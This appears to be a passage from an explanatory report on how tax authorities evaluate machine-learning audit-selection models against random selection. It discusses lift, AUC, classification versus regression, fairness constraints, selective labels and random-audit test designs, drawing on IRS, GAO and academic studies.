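In the audit example, this gives a range of about 10 to 41. Direct calculation gives a ratio of 34, which is within that range: raising capacity from 1% to 2% yields another €18.1 million, while raising ρ by 0.01 yields €0.53 million. The ratio grows as q shrinks, so the value of prediction relative to capacity falls as audits become scarcer. Accuracy can still matter most per audit at low capacity, because Perdomo compares total gains, not gains per audit.

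This comparison favors capacity, though, because raising capacity from 1% to 2% means doubling the audit staff, while raising ρ by 0.01 increases the model's existing correlation by a thirtieth. The gains are much closer when each increases by a tenth. A thousand more audits would find €1.9 million, and raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.33 would find €1.6 million. Perdomo's ratio deliberately leaves out costs so that officials can add their own, and for tax audits those costs could easily reverse the ranking.

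Accuracy and capacity also increase each other's value. If an audit costs €1,700, an authority interested only in revenue should keep adding audits until the marginal one yields €1,700. That point is z = 2 (2.3% of returns) with ρ = 0.3 and z = 1.5 (6.7% of returns) with ρ = 0.4, so the better model makes nearly three times as many audits worthwhile. Perdomo similarly concludes that the efficient level of capacity rises in proportion to ρ.

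For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a return is understated at all, Perdomo finds that expanding capacity has an even larger advantage over improving prediction. The authority should expand until the share of returns it audits is close to the base rate, and only then concentrate on prediction. But Perdomo limits these results to interventions that mostly benefit the people who receive them, and warns against applying them to interventions like invasive medical examinations. Auditing a correct return is more like such an examination than like a vaccine. Perdomo also shows that prediction adds little when outcomes hardly vary. If the standard deviation were €50 instead of €2,000, a perfect score would raise the yield per audit only from €500 to €633.

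Other programmes are designed to reach particular people, whatever the sums involved. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure the share of the worst-off people that a programme manages to screen. Assuming joint normality, they find that a small increase in screening capacity raises this share more than an equal increase in R-squared when R-squared is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than the group. Improving prediction raises the share more when R-squared is close to zero, or when it is close to one and capacity matches the size of the group.

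The first gains in accuracy are valuable for audits too. In the example, raising R-squared from 0 to 0.01 adds €5.3 million, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 would add less than €0.3 million. The last gain is small because a nearly perfect model makes its mistakes around the cutoff, where it swaps one return for another worth almost as much. In a programme that measures success by the number of people it correctly selects, each such swap instead reduces the total by one whole person.

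Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tested their theory on German employment records, using a model that predicted how long new jobseekers would stay out of work, with an R-squared of 0.15. If the employment office screened 10% of jobseekers, it would reach 28% of those who went on to be unemployed for over a year, a lift of 2.8. To reach 75% of a high-risk group, it would have to screen as many people as are in the group, plus about another 25% of all jobseekers. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper had an R-squared 5% lower and reached 1% to 8% fewer of the high-risk jobseekers. The office could use the tree and spend the savings on more screening. A tax authority can do the same, but it has to count the cost of unnecessary audits, whereas Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that screening the wrong person does no harm.

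*Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) studies what new information, such as additional reports from banks, is worth to a tax authority. It finds that the value is proportional to the variance in audit effects that the information explains, which corresponds to ρ² rather than ρ. The difference probably arises because the paper lets the authority adjust each group's audit rate, so a stronger signal justifies larger changes in those rates as well as better-targeted ones. In the yield formula, the authority always audits the top 1%, however inaccurate the score is. The paper's measure of value also includes deterrence and the costs that audits impose on taxpayers.

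The yield formula assumes that tax returns stay the same, but taxpayers may report differently if they know a model is checking them. If they declare more of their income as a result, a low yield per audit could be a sign of success. Paradisi and Sartori, in *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, find that a sufficiently precise model can let the authority collect almost all the tax due while the audits bring in very little, because the threat of an audit has already persuaded people to declare their income.

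### When adjustments are not normal

If adjustments followed a bell curve with an average of €500 and a standard deviation of €2,000, 40% of taxpayers would have overpaid. In real audit data, many adjustments are exactly zero and a few are very large, so the correlation no longer determines the yield.

Suppose first that the logarithms of the adjustments follow a bell curve. This is a log-normal distribution, and it has a long tail of large values. With r as the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the adjustment, s as the standard deviation of the logarithms and Φ as the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the yield per audit is

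μ × Φ(rs − z) / q

If adjustments average €500 with a standard deviation of €2,000, s is 1.68. If r is 0.5, the best possible predictions from the score have a correlation of only 0.25 with the adjustments themselves. With that correlation, the normal formula gives €1,850 per audit, but the true figure is €3,440 because the cases with the highest scores are more likely to have the very large adjustments in the long tail.

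The error can also go the other way. A score might separate the pool into two halves, with average adjustments of €0 and €1,000, and rank returns at random within each half. If the standard deviation is again €2,000, this score also has a correlation of 0.25, but auditing its top 1% yields an average of €1,000 per return. The score is good at identifying returns that are not worth auditing, but it does not show which of the others are best.

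An authority can avoid assuming any distribution by drawing a cumulative yield curve. An analyst takes returns whose true adjustments are known, sorts them from highest score to lowest, and plots the share of the money found against the share of returns audited. Random selection gives a straight diagonal line, because auditing 10% of returns at random finds 10% of the money on average. The height of the curve divided by the share audited is the lift in money, and the slope is the expected yield of the next audit divided by the pool average. In the normal example, the highest-scoring 1% of returns contain 4.2% of the money, a lift of 4.2.

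Battaglini and colleagues drew a curve of this kind for Italian audits, starting from the bottom of the ranking. Discarding the 40% of audits with the lowest predicted evasion would have lost about 20% of the evasion that auditors detected, compared with 40% if the discarded audits had been chosen at random. The top 60% therefore contained about 80% of the detected evasion, a lift of 1.3, although the model's R-squared was only 0.131.

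A model can rank well and still have a low R-squared, because random variation that no model could predict lowers R-squared. Suppose there are equal numbers of restaurants and dentists, and one in ten restaurants and one in a hundred dentists understate their tax by €10,000. A model that knows only the occupation predicts the correct averages, €1,000 for every restaurant and €100 for every dentist. Its R-squared is still below 0.04, because each restaurant's adjustment is either €0 or €10,000, never close to €1,000. Yet auditing only restaurants finds an average of €1,000 per audit, compared with €550 for random selection, and no method could do better knowing only the occupation.

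Because of selective labels, the Italian curve covers only returns that the agency chose to audit. A curve for the whole population requires random audits. Black and colleagues trained and tested their models on the IRS's random audits for this reason, but they note earlier research showing that even those audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes. A curve drawn from them would understate how well a model finds this evasion.

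### Same AUC, different yield

If scores and adjustments were jointly normal, two models with the same AUC would also have the same yield, since both would depend only on ρ. With real adjustments they can be far apart. Consider ten returns, of which one understates the tax by €9,000, another by €1,000, and eight are correct. Three models rank them as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
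| Rank of the €9,000 return | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank of the €1,000 return | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Yield from 1 audit | €9,000 | €1,000 | €0 |
| Yield from 3 audits | €9,000 | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Yield from 4 audits | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

Each model ranks the understated return above the correct one in 14 of the 16 possible pairs. With one audit, Model A yields €9,000 and Model B yields €1,000, which is no more than the average from random selection. These two models have identical hit rates at every capacity and differ only in the size of the adjustment they find first, which AUC ignores. Model C ranks a correct return first, so it yields nothing with one audit, but it yields the most of the three with three audits. With four audits, all three models find every understated return and yield the same amount.

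### Putting a price on errors

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every cutoff, this curve plots the share of understated returns the model flags against the share of correct returns it flags by mistake. The area is a poor guide to yield, but the curve is useful once someone has decided how serious each kind of error is.

Battiston, Gamba and Santoro (2020), in *A framework for the evaluation of preemptive tax administration policies*, work this out for interventions meant to prevent evasion, such as warning letters and early audits. They define the social loss from a model's errors as

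loss = a × (cases missed) + b × (false alarms)

Here b is the average cost of an intervention. It includes the taxpayer's time and the authority's expenses, which count for more than their face value because the taxes that pay for them distort the economy. The benefit of a successful intervention, after subtracting that cost, is a. Lowering the cutoff catches more cases but produces more false alarms, and the loss is smallest where the slope of the ROC curve equals

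(b/a) × (number of compliant taxpayers / number of non-compliant taxpayers)

In their application, a is €1,000 and b is €500. For a pool with 100 understated returns and 900 correct ones, the best slope would then be 4.5. This means the authority should keep lowering the cutoff as long as at least one in three of the additional interventions reaches a taxpayer who needs it.

Battiston and colleagues tested the method on 662,241 Italian sole proprietors and self-employed people from 2007 to 2011. Italy's tax agency estimated what each business should earn from the inputs it reported, and a business that declared at least that much was less likely to face an audit. Some taxpayers adjusted their figures to make their declared revenue match the estimate exactly. The researchers trained and tested 6,000 models to predict who would do this. The best was usually a random forest, which caught 70%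 to 80% of these taxpayers and wrongly flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of the others. Its errors in predicting 2011 behaviour cost €1.9 million, about half the cost of intervening at random.

Those amounts depend on the values of a and b, which the researchers chose, and on the assumption that every intervention aimed at the right person works. Like AUC, the formula also treats all missed cases as equally expensive, which is a problem when a few taxpayers owe most of the money. In *Machine learning and the optimization of prediction-based policies*, Battiston, Gamba and Santoro (2024) used a later version that lets the cost of an error vary from case to case, and found that the method could substantially increase revenue.

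The best cutoff may also require more audits than the authority can do. If one in three additional audits would still be worthwhile when staff run out of time, capacity sets the cutoff, and the authority should choose the model with the smallest loss at that capacity. With a and b fixed, that is the model with the highest hit rate. If the cost of a missed return rises with the amount of tax concealed, a different model may have the smallest loss.

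## Predicting who underpays versus predicting how much

Before it trains a model, a tax authority has to decide what the model should predict. A classifier estimates the probability that a return understates the tax by more than some threshold, such as $200. A regression model estimates the average adjustment among returns with the same features, counting the correct ones as zero. The authority can use either estimate as a risk score, but the two can rank the same returns in opposite orders, so a model that is better at spotting errors can bring in less money.

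Suppose a café owner has a 90% chance of owing another $300, and a landlord has a 20% chance of owing another $20,000.

| | Café owner | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error above $200 | 90% | 20% |
| Size of the error, if there is one | $300 | $20,000 |
| Expected adjustment | $270 | $4,000 |
| Classifier's ranking | 1st | 2nd |
| Regression's ranking | 2nd | 1st |

Auditing 100 people like the café owner would find about 90 errors and $27,000. Auditing 100 people like the landlord would find about 20 errors and $400,000. Both models are exactly right about both taxpayers. The classifier brings in less because it ignores the second factor in

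expected adjustment = probability of an error × average size of an error

The size of an error affects a classifier's ranking only through the threshold. If the threshold were $1,000, the café owner's probability would drop to zero and the classifier would rank the landlord higher. But it would still treat a $2,000 error and a $2 million error the same.

None of this matters if the returns most likely to contain an error also contain the largest ones. In US data they don't.

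### One set of audits, five models

Black and colleagues compared the two approaches using 71,900 random IRS audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained their models on three quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest, weighting each return so that the results represented all individual taxpayers. They ranked the test returns with each model and calculated what audits of the top 0.644%, equivalent to 1,125,000 audits a year, would have found.

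One classifier used linear discriminant analysis, to approximate the IRS's traditional method. The others used random forests and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. In the table, the tax per audit is the total divided by 1,125,000. Dividing the tax per audit by the hit rate gives the approximate tax per error found.

| Model | Predicts | Tax found per year | No-change rate | Tax per audit | Tax per error found |
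|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | $29.40 billion | 0% | $26,100 | $26,100 |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $9,100 | $11,800 |
| Gradient boosting | Amount | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $9,100 | $11,300 |
| Linear discriminant | Probability | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $5,400 | $6,200 |
| Gradient boosting | Probability | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $3,600 | $3,800 |
| Random forest | Probability | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $2,700 | $2,800 |

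Apart from the oracle, the more money a model found, the higher its no-change rate. The returns that the random-forest classifier selected almost always contained errors, but those errors were less than half as large as the ones the linear model found. A random-forest regression trained on the same returns to predict the amount underpaid found more than three times as much money as the classifier. About 23% of the regression's audits were also on the oracle's list, while the classifier's share rounded to zero.

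Raising the threshold brings a classifier's yield closer to a regression's. Audits selected by the random-forest classifier found $4.92 billion with a threshold of $1,000, $6.48 billion with $5,000, and $10.1 billion with $10,000, the last being about as much as with the regression. The classifier's no-change rate at the $10,000 threshold was 64.1%. The paper defines a no-change audit as one that finds less than the threshold, so the 64.1% may include many audits that found several thousand dollars.

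### Who gets audited

The random-forest classifier selected almost exclusively people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. The gradient-boosting classifier also selected mainly people with middle incomes. Under the linear model, audit rates rose roughly with income. Under the regressions, they rose almost steadily and were close to the oracle's rates.

The classifiers select middle earners over high earners, even though the random audits show that high earners understate their tax more often and by larger amounts. Black and colleagues suggest that this is because errors on high-income returns are harder to predict. Suppose 60% of high earners understate their tax, but nothing on their returns distinguishes them from the other 40%. Every high earner then gets a score of 0.6. If only 30% of middle earners understate, but a recognisable few are almost certain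 to, those few get scores near 1 and are selected first. Flexible models are better than linear ones at finding such near-certain cases, which probably explains why the more accurate classifiers found less money.

The researchers also tried to make the random-forest classifier fairer between income groups, using constraints from research on algorithmic fairness:

| Constraint on the random-forest classifier | Tax found per year | No-change rate |
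|---|---|---|
| None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Audit rate never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| Same audit rate for every income group | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Same audit rate for non-compliant people in every group | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| The same, and also for compliant people | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |

The last three constraints applied during training and didn't achieve the equality they were meant to, because the training method equalises rates across all the model's predictions, while the authority uses only the top 0.644%. Adjusting each group's cutoff after training worked no better, because it barely changes the predictions the model is most confident about. The first constraint applied directly to the audit list and cost only $50 million, but it produced the same audit rate for everyone from the fourth income decile up. Predicting how much taxpayers underpaid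 shifted audits towards high earners without any constraint, and also raised revenue.

The choice can also affect racial disparities in audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the study also found that auditing more complex returns with larger total underreporting would raise revenue and reduce the disparity.

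### When money runs out before audits do

The regressions' advantage depends on holding the number of audits fixed. Black and colleagues estimated the cost of an audit from examiners' hours and pay, and found that audits in the highest income decile could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. The audits selected by the random-forest regression cost $500 million in total, and those selected by the classifier cost $80 million. The regression still yielded more after subtracting those costs, $9.72 billion compared with $2.97 billion. But $500 million was four times what they estimated the IRS spent on audits in an average year.

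They therefore repeated the exercise with a budget of $125 million, working down each list until the money ran out. The audits chosen by the random-forest classifier found $3.7 billion, and those chosen by the regression only $2.2 billion. An authority short of money should instead rank returns by expected adjustment per dollar of audit cost. If the café owner's audit costs $20 by letter and the landlord's costs $1,000 in person, the expected adjustment per dollar is $13.50 for the café owner and $4 for the landlord, so the café owner ranks first again. With this ranking, the regression's audits found $21.1 billion and the classifier's $19.0 billion, and almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes.

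Those last two totals are probably much too high. The oracle found $41.0 billion under the same rule, more than any 1,125,000 audits could find, so the budget must have paid for far more audits, each very cheap. In the simulation, each of these limited mail audits finds everything that a line-by-line random audit found. The ranking by cost still helps explain why the IRS audited so many low earners in 2014. Black and colleagues point out that these audits are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to do them by mail and treats a failure to respond as an admission.

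### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody selected audits with these models, and the researchers had no access to the IRS's formulas. The data are old, and the IRS now audits less than a third of the simulated share of returns, which could change how the models rank.

The results also rest on a small sample. The test set contained about 18,000 returns, and 0.644% of that is about 116, though the actual number behind each result depends on the weights. The main results come without margins of error. The gap between $3 billion and $10 billion is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since two different algorithms showed it, but the $20 million difference between the two regressions could easily be due to chance.

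The regressions are probably more valuable than they look, because random audits miss some evasion at high incomes and because the researchers capped the most extreme adjustments at the 99th percentile. However, random audits are the IRS's most thorough, so ordinary audits of the same people may not find the missed evasion either.

### Worse than random at what?

The yield per audit is the hit rate times the average error found. If no audit lowers anyone's tax, dividing this by the same product for the whole pool gives

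lift in money = lift in hits × (average error found / average error in the pool)

A classifier yields less money per audit than random selection when the underpayments it finds are small enough to outweigh its higher hit rate. If it finds underpayers four times as often as random selection, this happens when their underpayments average less than a quarter of those found by random audits.

Where errors are common, a classifier can't raise the hit rate far above that of random selection, so it has much less room to pick smaller errors and still find more money. In the random audits that Henderson and colleagues used, 46.9% of returns needed a change, which limits a classifier to about 2.1 times the hit rate of random selection. Even a classifier that selected only returns needing a change would find less money than random selection if the errors it found averaged less than 47% of the usual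 size.

The most tightly constrained model in Black and colleagues' fairness tests was right about 86% of the time, but the audits it selected found only about $470 each. Their comparison doesn't include random selection, so we don't know whether this model would have raised more money than a lottery. An authority should choose its measure before it sees the results. If it wants revenue, it should compare the model's yield with that of random selection. If it mainly wants to avoid auditing correct returns, it should compare hit rates.

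### The case for each measure

The main argument for the hit rate is that raising it means fewer audits of people who have done nothing wrong. IRS officials told GAO that a low no-change rate shows the agency is finding non-compliant taxpayers, and IRS policy treats sparing compliant ones as a form of fairness. Auditing only for large amounts may also leave small-scale evasion undeterred, a question Black and colleagues left for later work. The hit rate is also easier to measure, because one enormous adjustment can't distort it.

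The argument for the amount is that unpaid tax is what the authority is trying to find, and a count of errors treats $300 and $20,000 alike. An authority that cares about both can put a price on auditing a correct return and subtract it from the score:

score = expected adjustment − price × probability of no change

Auditing the café owner is worth $270 − 0.1 × P and auditing the landlord is worth $4,000 − 0.8 × P, where P is the amount the authority would give up to avoid auditing one correct return. The two are equal when P is about $5,300, so the authority should audit the café owner first only if P is higher than that.

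The same calculation applies to Black and colleagues' results. Compared with the classifier, the random-forest regression audited about 223,000 more people who owed little or nothing extra, but it found $6.75 billion more after audit costs. Choosing the classifier therefore means giving up about $30,000 for each of these audits avoided. The harm from an audit's time, worry and delayed refunds would have to be very large to justify that, although the break-even value is lower if the authority counts tax as a transfer from taxpayers to the government rather than a pure gain.

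Avoiding unnecessary audits can mean giving up much less money when two models find similar amounts. The gradient-boosting regression selected about 37,000 fewer people for unnecessary audits than the random-forest regression and found only $20 million less, or roughly $540 for each unnecessary audit avoided. Most authorities would probably accept that loss to avoid the extra audits.

### How the IRS judges its models

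The IRS has used both measures, sometimes in the same division. It judged its refundable-credit system, the Dependent Database, mainly by the no-change rate. But GAO found in 2024 that officials had in recent years chosen to maximise dollars when deciding how many audits of each type the division would do.

From 2009 to 2024, the Dependent Database's scoring model was a classifier. It used 44 rules that predicted a "change", each with a confidence value, and combined the values of the rules a return triggered. GAO noticed that a return could trigger every rule that another return did, plus more, and still score lower. For example, if the score were a simple average, a return that triggered one rule with a confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9, but triggering a second rule with a confidence of 0.5 would lower the score to 0.7.

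When the IRS piloted a replacement model, it measured revenue as well as the no-change rate. The new model picked largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but it also picked many people whose audits ended by default because they didn't reply or didn't send enough evidence. Defaults can count as changes, so they may explain some of the lower rate. The IRS introduced the model in 2024. GAO recommended that the IRS measure revenue routinely and calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all audits, excluding all defaults, and excluding only defaults where the taxpayer didn't reply.

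The IRS agreed, and in January 2025 it told GAO that its annual review of the system now covered revenue protected as well as the no-change rate. The agency planned to add the three no-change rates that June. GAO asked for documents to confirm the change and still listed both recommendations as open in mid-2026. Staff losses may slow the work, since the IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI, according to GAO.

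The IRS has also moved its audits towards larger amounts. It cut new audits of the earned income tax credit, a refundable credit for people with low and moderate incomes, from 183,607 in fiscal 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal 2024, while its other audits in the same division more than doubled. The IRS now picks the most productive credit cases as returns arrive instead of auditing a fixed number, according to a letter from an advisory subcommittee published by the Treasury Department (2024). Elzayn and colleagues' finding about larger amounts prompted the IRS to begin testing a model in August 2024 to detect overstated business expenses on returns claiming these credits. TIGTA reports that the IRS evaluates its new credit models by dollars assessed, revenue protected and the no-change rate, which leaves open what it will do if those measures conflict.

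The two measures have already conflicted elsewhere in the IRS. Its small-business division started work on a new model for selecting individual returns around January 2020. Pilot tests suggested that the model would yield more tax per hour of examiners' time but also a higher no-change rate. By May 2025, according to TIGTA, managers had not decided whether to use it.

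## How to test a model against random selection

A tax authority that wants to test a model usually starts with its own audit files, because it already knows how those audits ended. But inspectors chose which returns to audit, often for reasons that don't appear on the returns. Suppose a pool contains 2,000 restaurants and 8,000 landlords. Inspectors audit a restaurant only after a tip-off from a former employee, but they pick landlords more or less haphazardly.

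| | Restaurants | Landlords | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Audited by inspectors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Understated, among those audited | 80 (80%) | 19 (19%) | 99 (49.5%) |
| Understated, among all returns | 170 (8.5%) | 1,530 (19.1%) | 1,700 (17%) |

A model trained on these audits learns that restaurants usually understate their tax and landlords usually don't. On other audits chosen in the same way, it has a hit rate of 80% and an AUC of about 0.8. But the sign of evasion was the tip-offs, which weren't in the model's data. When the model chooses from the whole pool, it picks restaurants again, though there have been no tip-offs about most of them. Its hit rate falls to 8.5%, half that of random selection, and its AUC falls to 0.44.

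This is the problem of selective labels, a term that machine-learning researchers took up after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medicine has long called a closely related problem verification bias. It arises when researchers judge a diagnostic test using only the patients whom doctors sent for a definitive test. The 2026 paper studies models that look for heart disease in ECG traces, where doctors decide whom to test partly on clinical information the model lacks, much as the inspectors relied on tip-offs.

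Black and colleagues had data on 791,900 risk-selected IRS audits from 2014, about eleven times the number of random audits they had. They used the risk-selected audits to show whom the IRS was auditing, but not to train or test their models.

### The base rate must come from the same pool

A hit rate of 34% would be twice the base rate of the whole pool in the example, but well below the 49.5% among the returns inspectors audited. To calculate lift, the authority needs the base rate of the pool the model selects from.

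The IRS's random audits show how much the choice of pool matters. Henderson and colleagues report that the average adjustment in the 2014 sample, which overrepresents people with high incomes, was $5,024, but $1,218 after reweighting to represent all taxpayers. If a model found $3,000 per audit when choosing from that sample, an analyst who compared it with the national average would conclude that it found about 2.5 times as much as random selection. Random selection from the same sample would have found $5,024 per audit, two thirds more than the model.

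### A separate programme of random audits

An authority that audits a random sample of returns, as the IRS does in its National Research Program, can use the results to test any model, even one built after the audits. It uses the model to score the sampled returns and checks how much the highest-scoring ones yielded. The drawback is that the sample contains few high-scoring returns. If the authority can audit 1% of returns, a sample of 4,000 contains only about 40 that the model would have selected.

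The authority can instead compare the audits the model selected with the random ones, but this assumes that examiners are equally thorough in both. At the IRS, random audits are more thorough than operational ones, so the comparison can make a good model look worse than it is.

The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting even in thorough audits, GAO reports. The IRS compares examiners with a hypothetical best one, and this adjustment raises its estimate of annual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. The lift would not change if examiners missed the same share of every kind of evasion, but the adjustment is proportionally larger for sole proprietors, whose estimated underreporting rises from $34 billion to $80 billion. A model that targets sole proprietors could therefore be selecting returns with more unpaid tax than the audits detect.

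IRS officials told GAO that field tests of this adjustment are difficult because the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice. By July 2025 the IRS was working on a new method with an outside group. An agenda published by the Tax Policy Center (2026) for a June research conference lists a talk by an IRS economist on a new estimator for audits with imperfect detection.

The IRS has run something close to a direct test of a model against random selection. For tax year 2019, it drew 4,000 returns with its traditional random method and 2,500 that a model scored as likely to produce a large tax change. It also drew 1,500 at random from subgroups meant to reveal new kinds of noncompliance. All these audits belonged to the same research programme, but an analyst would still have to weight the traditional sample before comparing the results.

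Results have been slow. In October 2023 the IRS still didn't have all the 2019 data, and it had already stopped using the traditional method after 2019. GAO warned that, because of statistical variability, it "could take years" to know whether the new approach works. The evaluation plan the IRS wrote in October 2024 includes comparing predicted with actual no-change rates, but in May 2025 officials told GAO that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

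### A random share of each year's audits

An authority can also reserve part of its ordinary audit capacity, say a tenth, for returns chosen at random. The same examiners audit these and the model's selections in the same year, under the same rules, and ideally without knowing which returns the model chose. The random returns must come from the whole pool that the model can choose from. If staff can drop random returns that look harmless, as IRS staff can with returns selected in the ordinary way, the remaining returns are no longer a random sample.

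Continuing to select some audits at random also helps when taxpayers change their behavior in response to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who repeatedly publishes a model and sees outcomes only for people who score above a cutoff. Retraining on those people alone can produce models arbitrarily far from the one that would be stable if every outcome were visible. A tax authority that audits only high-scoring returns likewise sees no outcomes below its cutoff, and random audits provide some of that missing information.

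Henderson and colleagues used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate how much yield an agency loses by selecting a share of its audits at random. Every return had a known outcome, so the simulation avoided selective labels. For each simulated year, each method chose 600 returns from 80% of that year's sample, about 11,000 returns on average. Results arrived a year late, so the first two years of audits were random. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsamples.

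In the table, "greedy" means auditing the returns with the largest predicted adjustments. The last two columns show the bias and typical error of each method's yearly estimate of the average adjustment across all taxpayers. Bias is the average error over many runs, ignoring its direction. Typical error (the root mean square) also includes random variation.

| Method | Tax found | No-change rate | Bias | Typical error |
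|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| Greedy with a random tenth, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random tenth only | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 4.3% | 40.8% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 34.2% |

The greedy method's lift of 3.4 understates the model's advantage because both totals include the two years of random selection. Over the seven years in which the model selected the audits, the lift was probably closer to 4.

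The gap is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was less than $1 million for both methods. That standard deviation understates the real uncertainty, because the 20 subsamples overlap heavily and come from the same audits. The result is strong evidence that a model can beat random selection on this sample, but the lift could be quite different in practice. The simulated authority audited about 5% of its pool, while the IRS audited about 0.2% of individual returns in 2025, and the simulation assumed that every audit cost the same.

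Selecting a fifth of the audits at random reduced the total to $38.7 million, and selecting two fifths at random reduced it to $33.1 million. The largest random share cost $10.5 million over seven years compared with the greedy method, or about $6,250 for each audit selected at random instead of by the model. The cost of the smallest share, a tenth, was within the margin of uncertainty.

An appendix compares the random forest with linear discriminant analysis, the older method behind the IRS's DIF score. The linear model predicted whether an adjustment would exceed $200, and the audits it selected found significantly less money than the forest's. The researchers call it only a rough stand-in for DIF. The two models also differ in what they predict, since the forest predicted the amount of the adjustment. In Black and colleagues' tests, audits selected by a linear classifier found more money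 than those selected by a random-forest classifier, so much of the forest's advantage may come from predicting amounts.

In the appendix, a random forest trained only on the past audits that were selected at random found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than one trained on all past audits. An authority can therefore train its model on both random and non-random audits, but should keep some random audits out of training and use them for the test.

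### How adaptive bin sampling works

Greedy selection makes a poor estimate of total underpayment because the estimate relies on the model's predictions for returns that nobody audits. If the model overestimates what landlords owe, they are audited and the results correct the error, but if it underestimates them, they are never audited and the error remains, which pulls the estimate down. A model trained mostly on large adjustments may also predict too much for ordinary returns, which would raise the estimate. The 16.4% bias is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which effect was stronger.

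Adaptive bin sampling is Henderson and colleagues' method of favouring riskier returns while keeping every return's chance of selection known. The version in the table works like this:

1. A random forest predicts the adjustment for every return.
2. The authority audits the returns with the largest predictions, using 80% of its capacity (480 of the 600 audits).
3. A formula turns the remaining predictions into risk weights without changing their order. A setting controls how strongly it favours high predictions.
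4. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins. Each bin must contain at least as many returns as there are audits left, here 120.
5. Each bin gets a probability in proportion to its average weight, with a minimum so that no bin is neglected.
6. For each of the 120 audits, the method draws a bin using those probabilities and then a return at random from that bin.
7. After the audits, each randomly drawn result is divided by the return's chance of selection. The 480 returns from step 2 were certain to be chosen, so they count once.

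Suppose each of the last 120 audits has a 75% chance of coming from a bin of 1,000 risky returns and a 25% chance of coming from a bin of 9,000 ordinary returns. A risky return's chance of selection is 120 × 0.75 / 1,000, or 9%, so each one audited represents about 11 returns. An ordinary return's chance is 120 × 0.25 / 9,000, or one-third of 1%, so each one audited represents 300.

The method would on average audit 90 risky and 30 ordinary returns. If risky returns owe $5,000 on average and ordinary ones $500, the simple average across those audits is $3,875. With weights of 11.1 for risky returns and 300 for ordinary ones, the total is 90 × $5,000 × 11.1 plus 30 × $500 × 300, or about $9.5 million. Dividing by all 10,000 returns gives the correct average of $950.

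The weights remove the bias but make the estimate vary more from sample to sample. A single ordinary return with a $20,000 adjustment would add $6 million to the estimated total. This is why adaptive bin sampling had a typical error of 34.2%, compared with 10.5% for the biased method with a random tenth. Henderson and colleagues still favour an unbiased estimate for public agencies, partly because US guidance has required statistically valid estimates of improper payments. More audits would reduce the random error but wouldn't necessarily remove a model's bias.

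The average adjustment across the pool is also the expected yield of a random audit, so it can serve as the baseline for testing the model. A baseline with a typical error of 34% is accurate enough to confirm a lift of 3 or 4, but not a lift of 1.2.

### Random assignment to selection methods

Another design randomly splits the pool of returns in half. The model selects 1% of one half for audit, and a lottery selects 1% of the other. The halves differ only by chance, so the difference in yield per audit measures the effect of the selection method. Adding a third group, in which inspectors choose the audits, also tests the existing selection method. Comparing only a model and inspectors, as in Senegal, leaves out the random baseline.

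The comparison assumes that audits in one group don't affect the other and that examiners treat both groups alike. It can mislead if inspectors see the model's list and copy it, or if the best examiners get the cases the model selected. Assigning each tax office to a single method makes copying harder, but offices differ from one another, so the test needs many of them.

When an authority compares a model with inspectors, some returns will be on both lists. At a fixed capacity, those returns add the same amount to both yields, so any difference in yield comes from the returns on only one list. If the authority compares the methods at several capacities, the shared returns can also affect the result, because the methods may rank them in a different order. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) makes a similar point about classifiers that accept their most confident predictions first,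 where a case's true label can decide which model wins even if both models agree on the case.

Comparing a random group that nobody audits with taxpayers who remain eligible for audit shows how audits affect later reporting. Slides from the June 2026 conference, published by the Tax Policy Center (2026), describe research that randomly placed some taxpayers in such a holdout group, which prevented them from being audited in later years. The comparison can't show how much tax random audits would have found, because the holdout group has no audit results.

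### Later audits and other stand-ins

A tax authority audits some returns in a later year after first passing them over. An analyst can use those results to estimate what a model would have found by choosing the same returns earlier, as Battaglini and colleagues did for Italy. This requires no extra audits, but it assumes that returns audited later resemble similar ones that were never audited. That assumption fails if a new tip-off prompted the later audit. The method also takes time, since the Italian agency has up to five years to audit a return.

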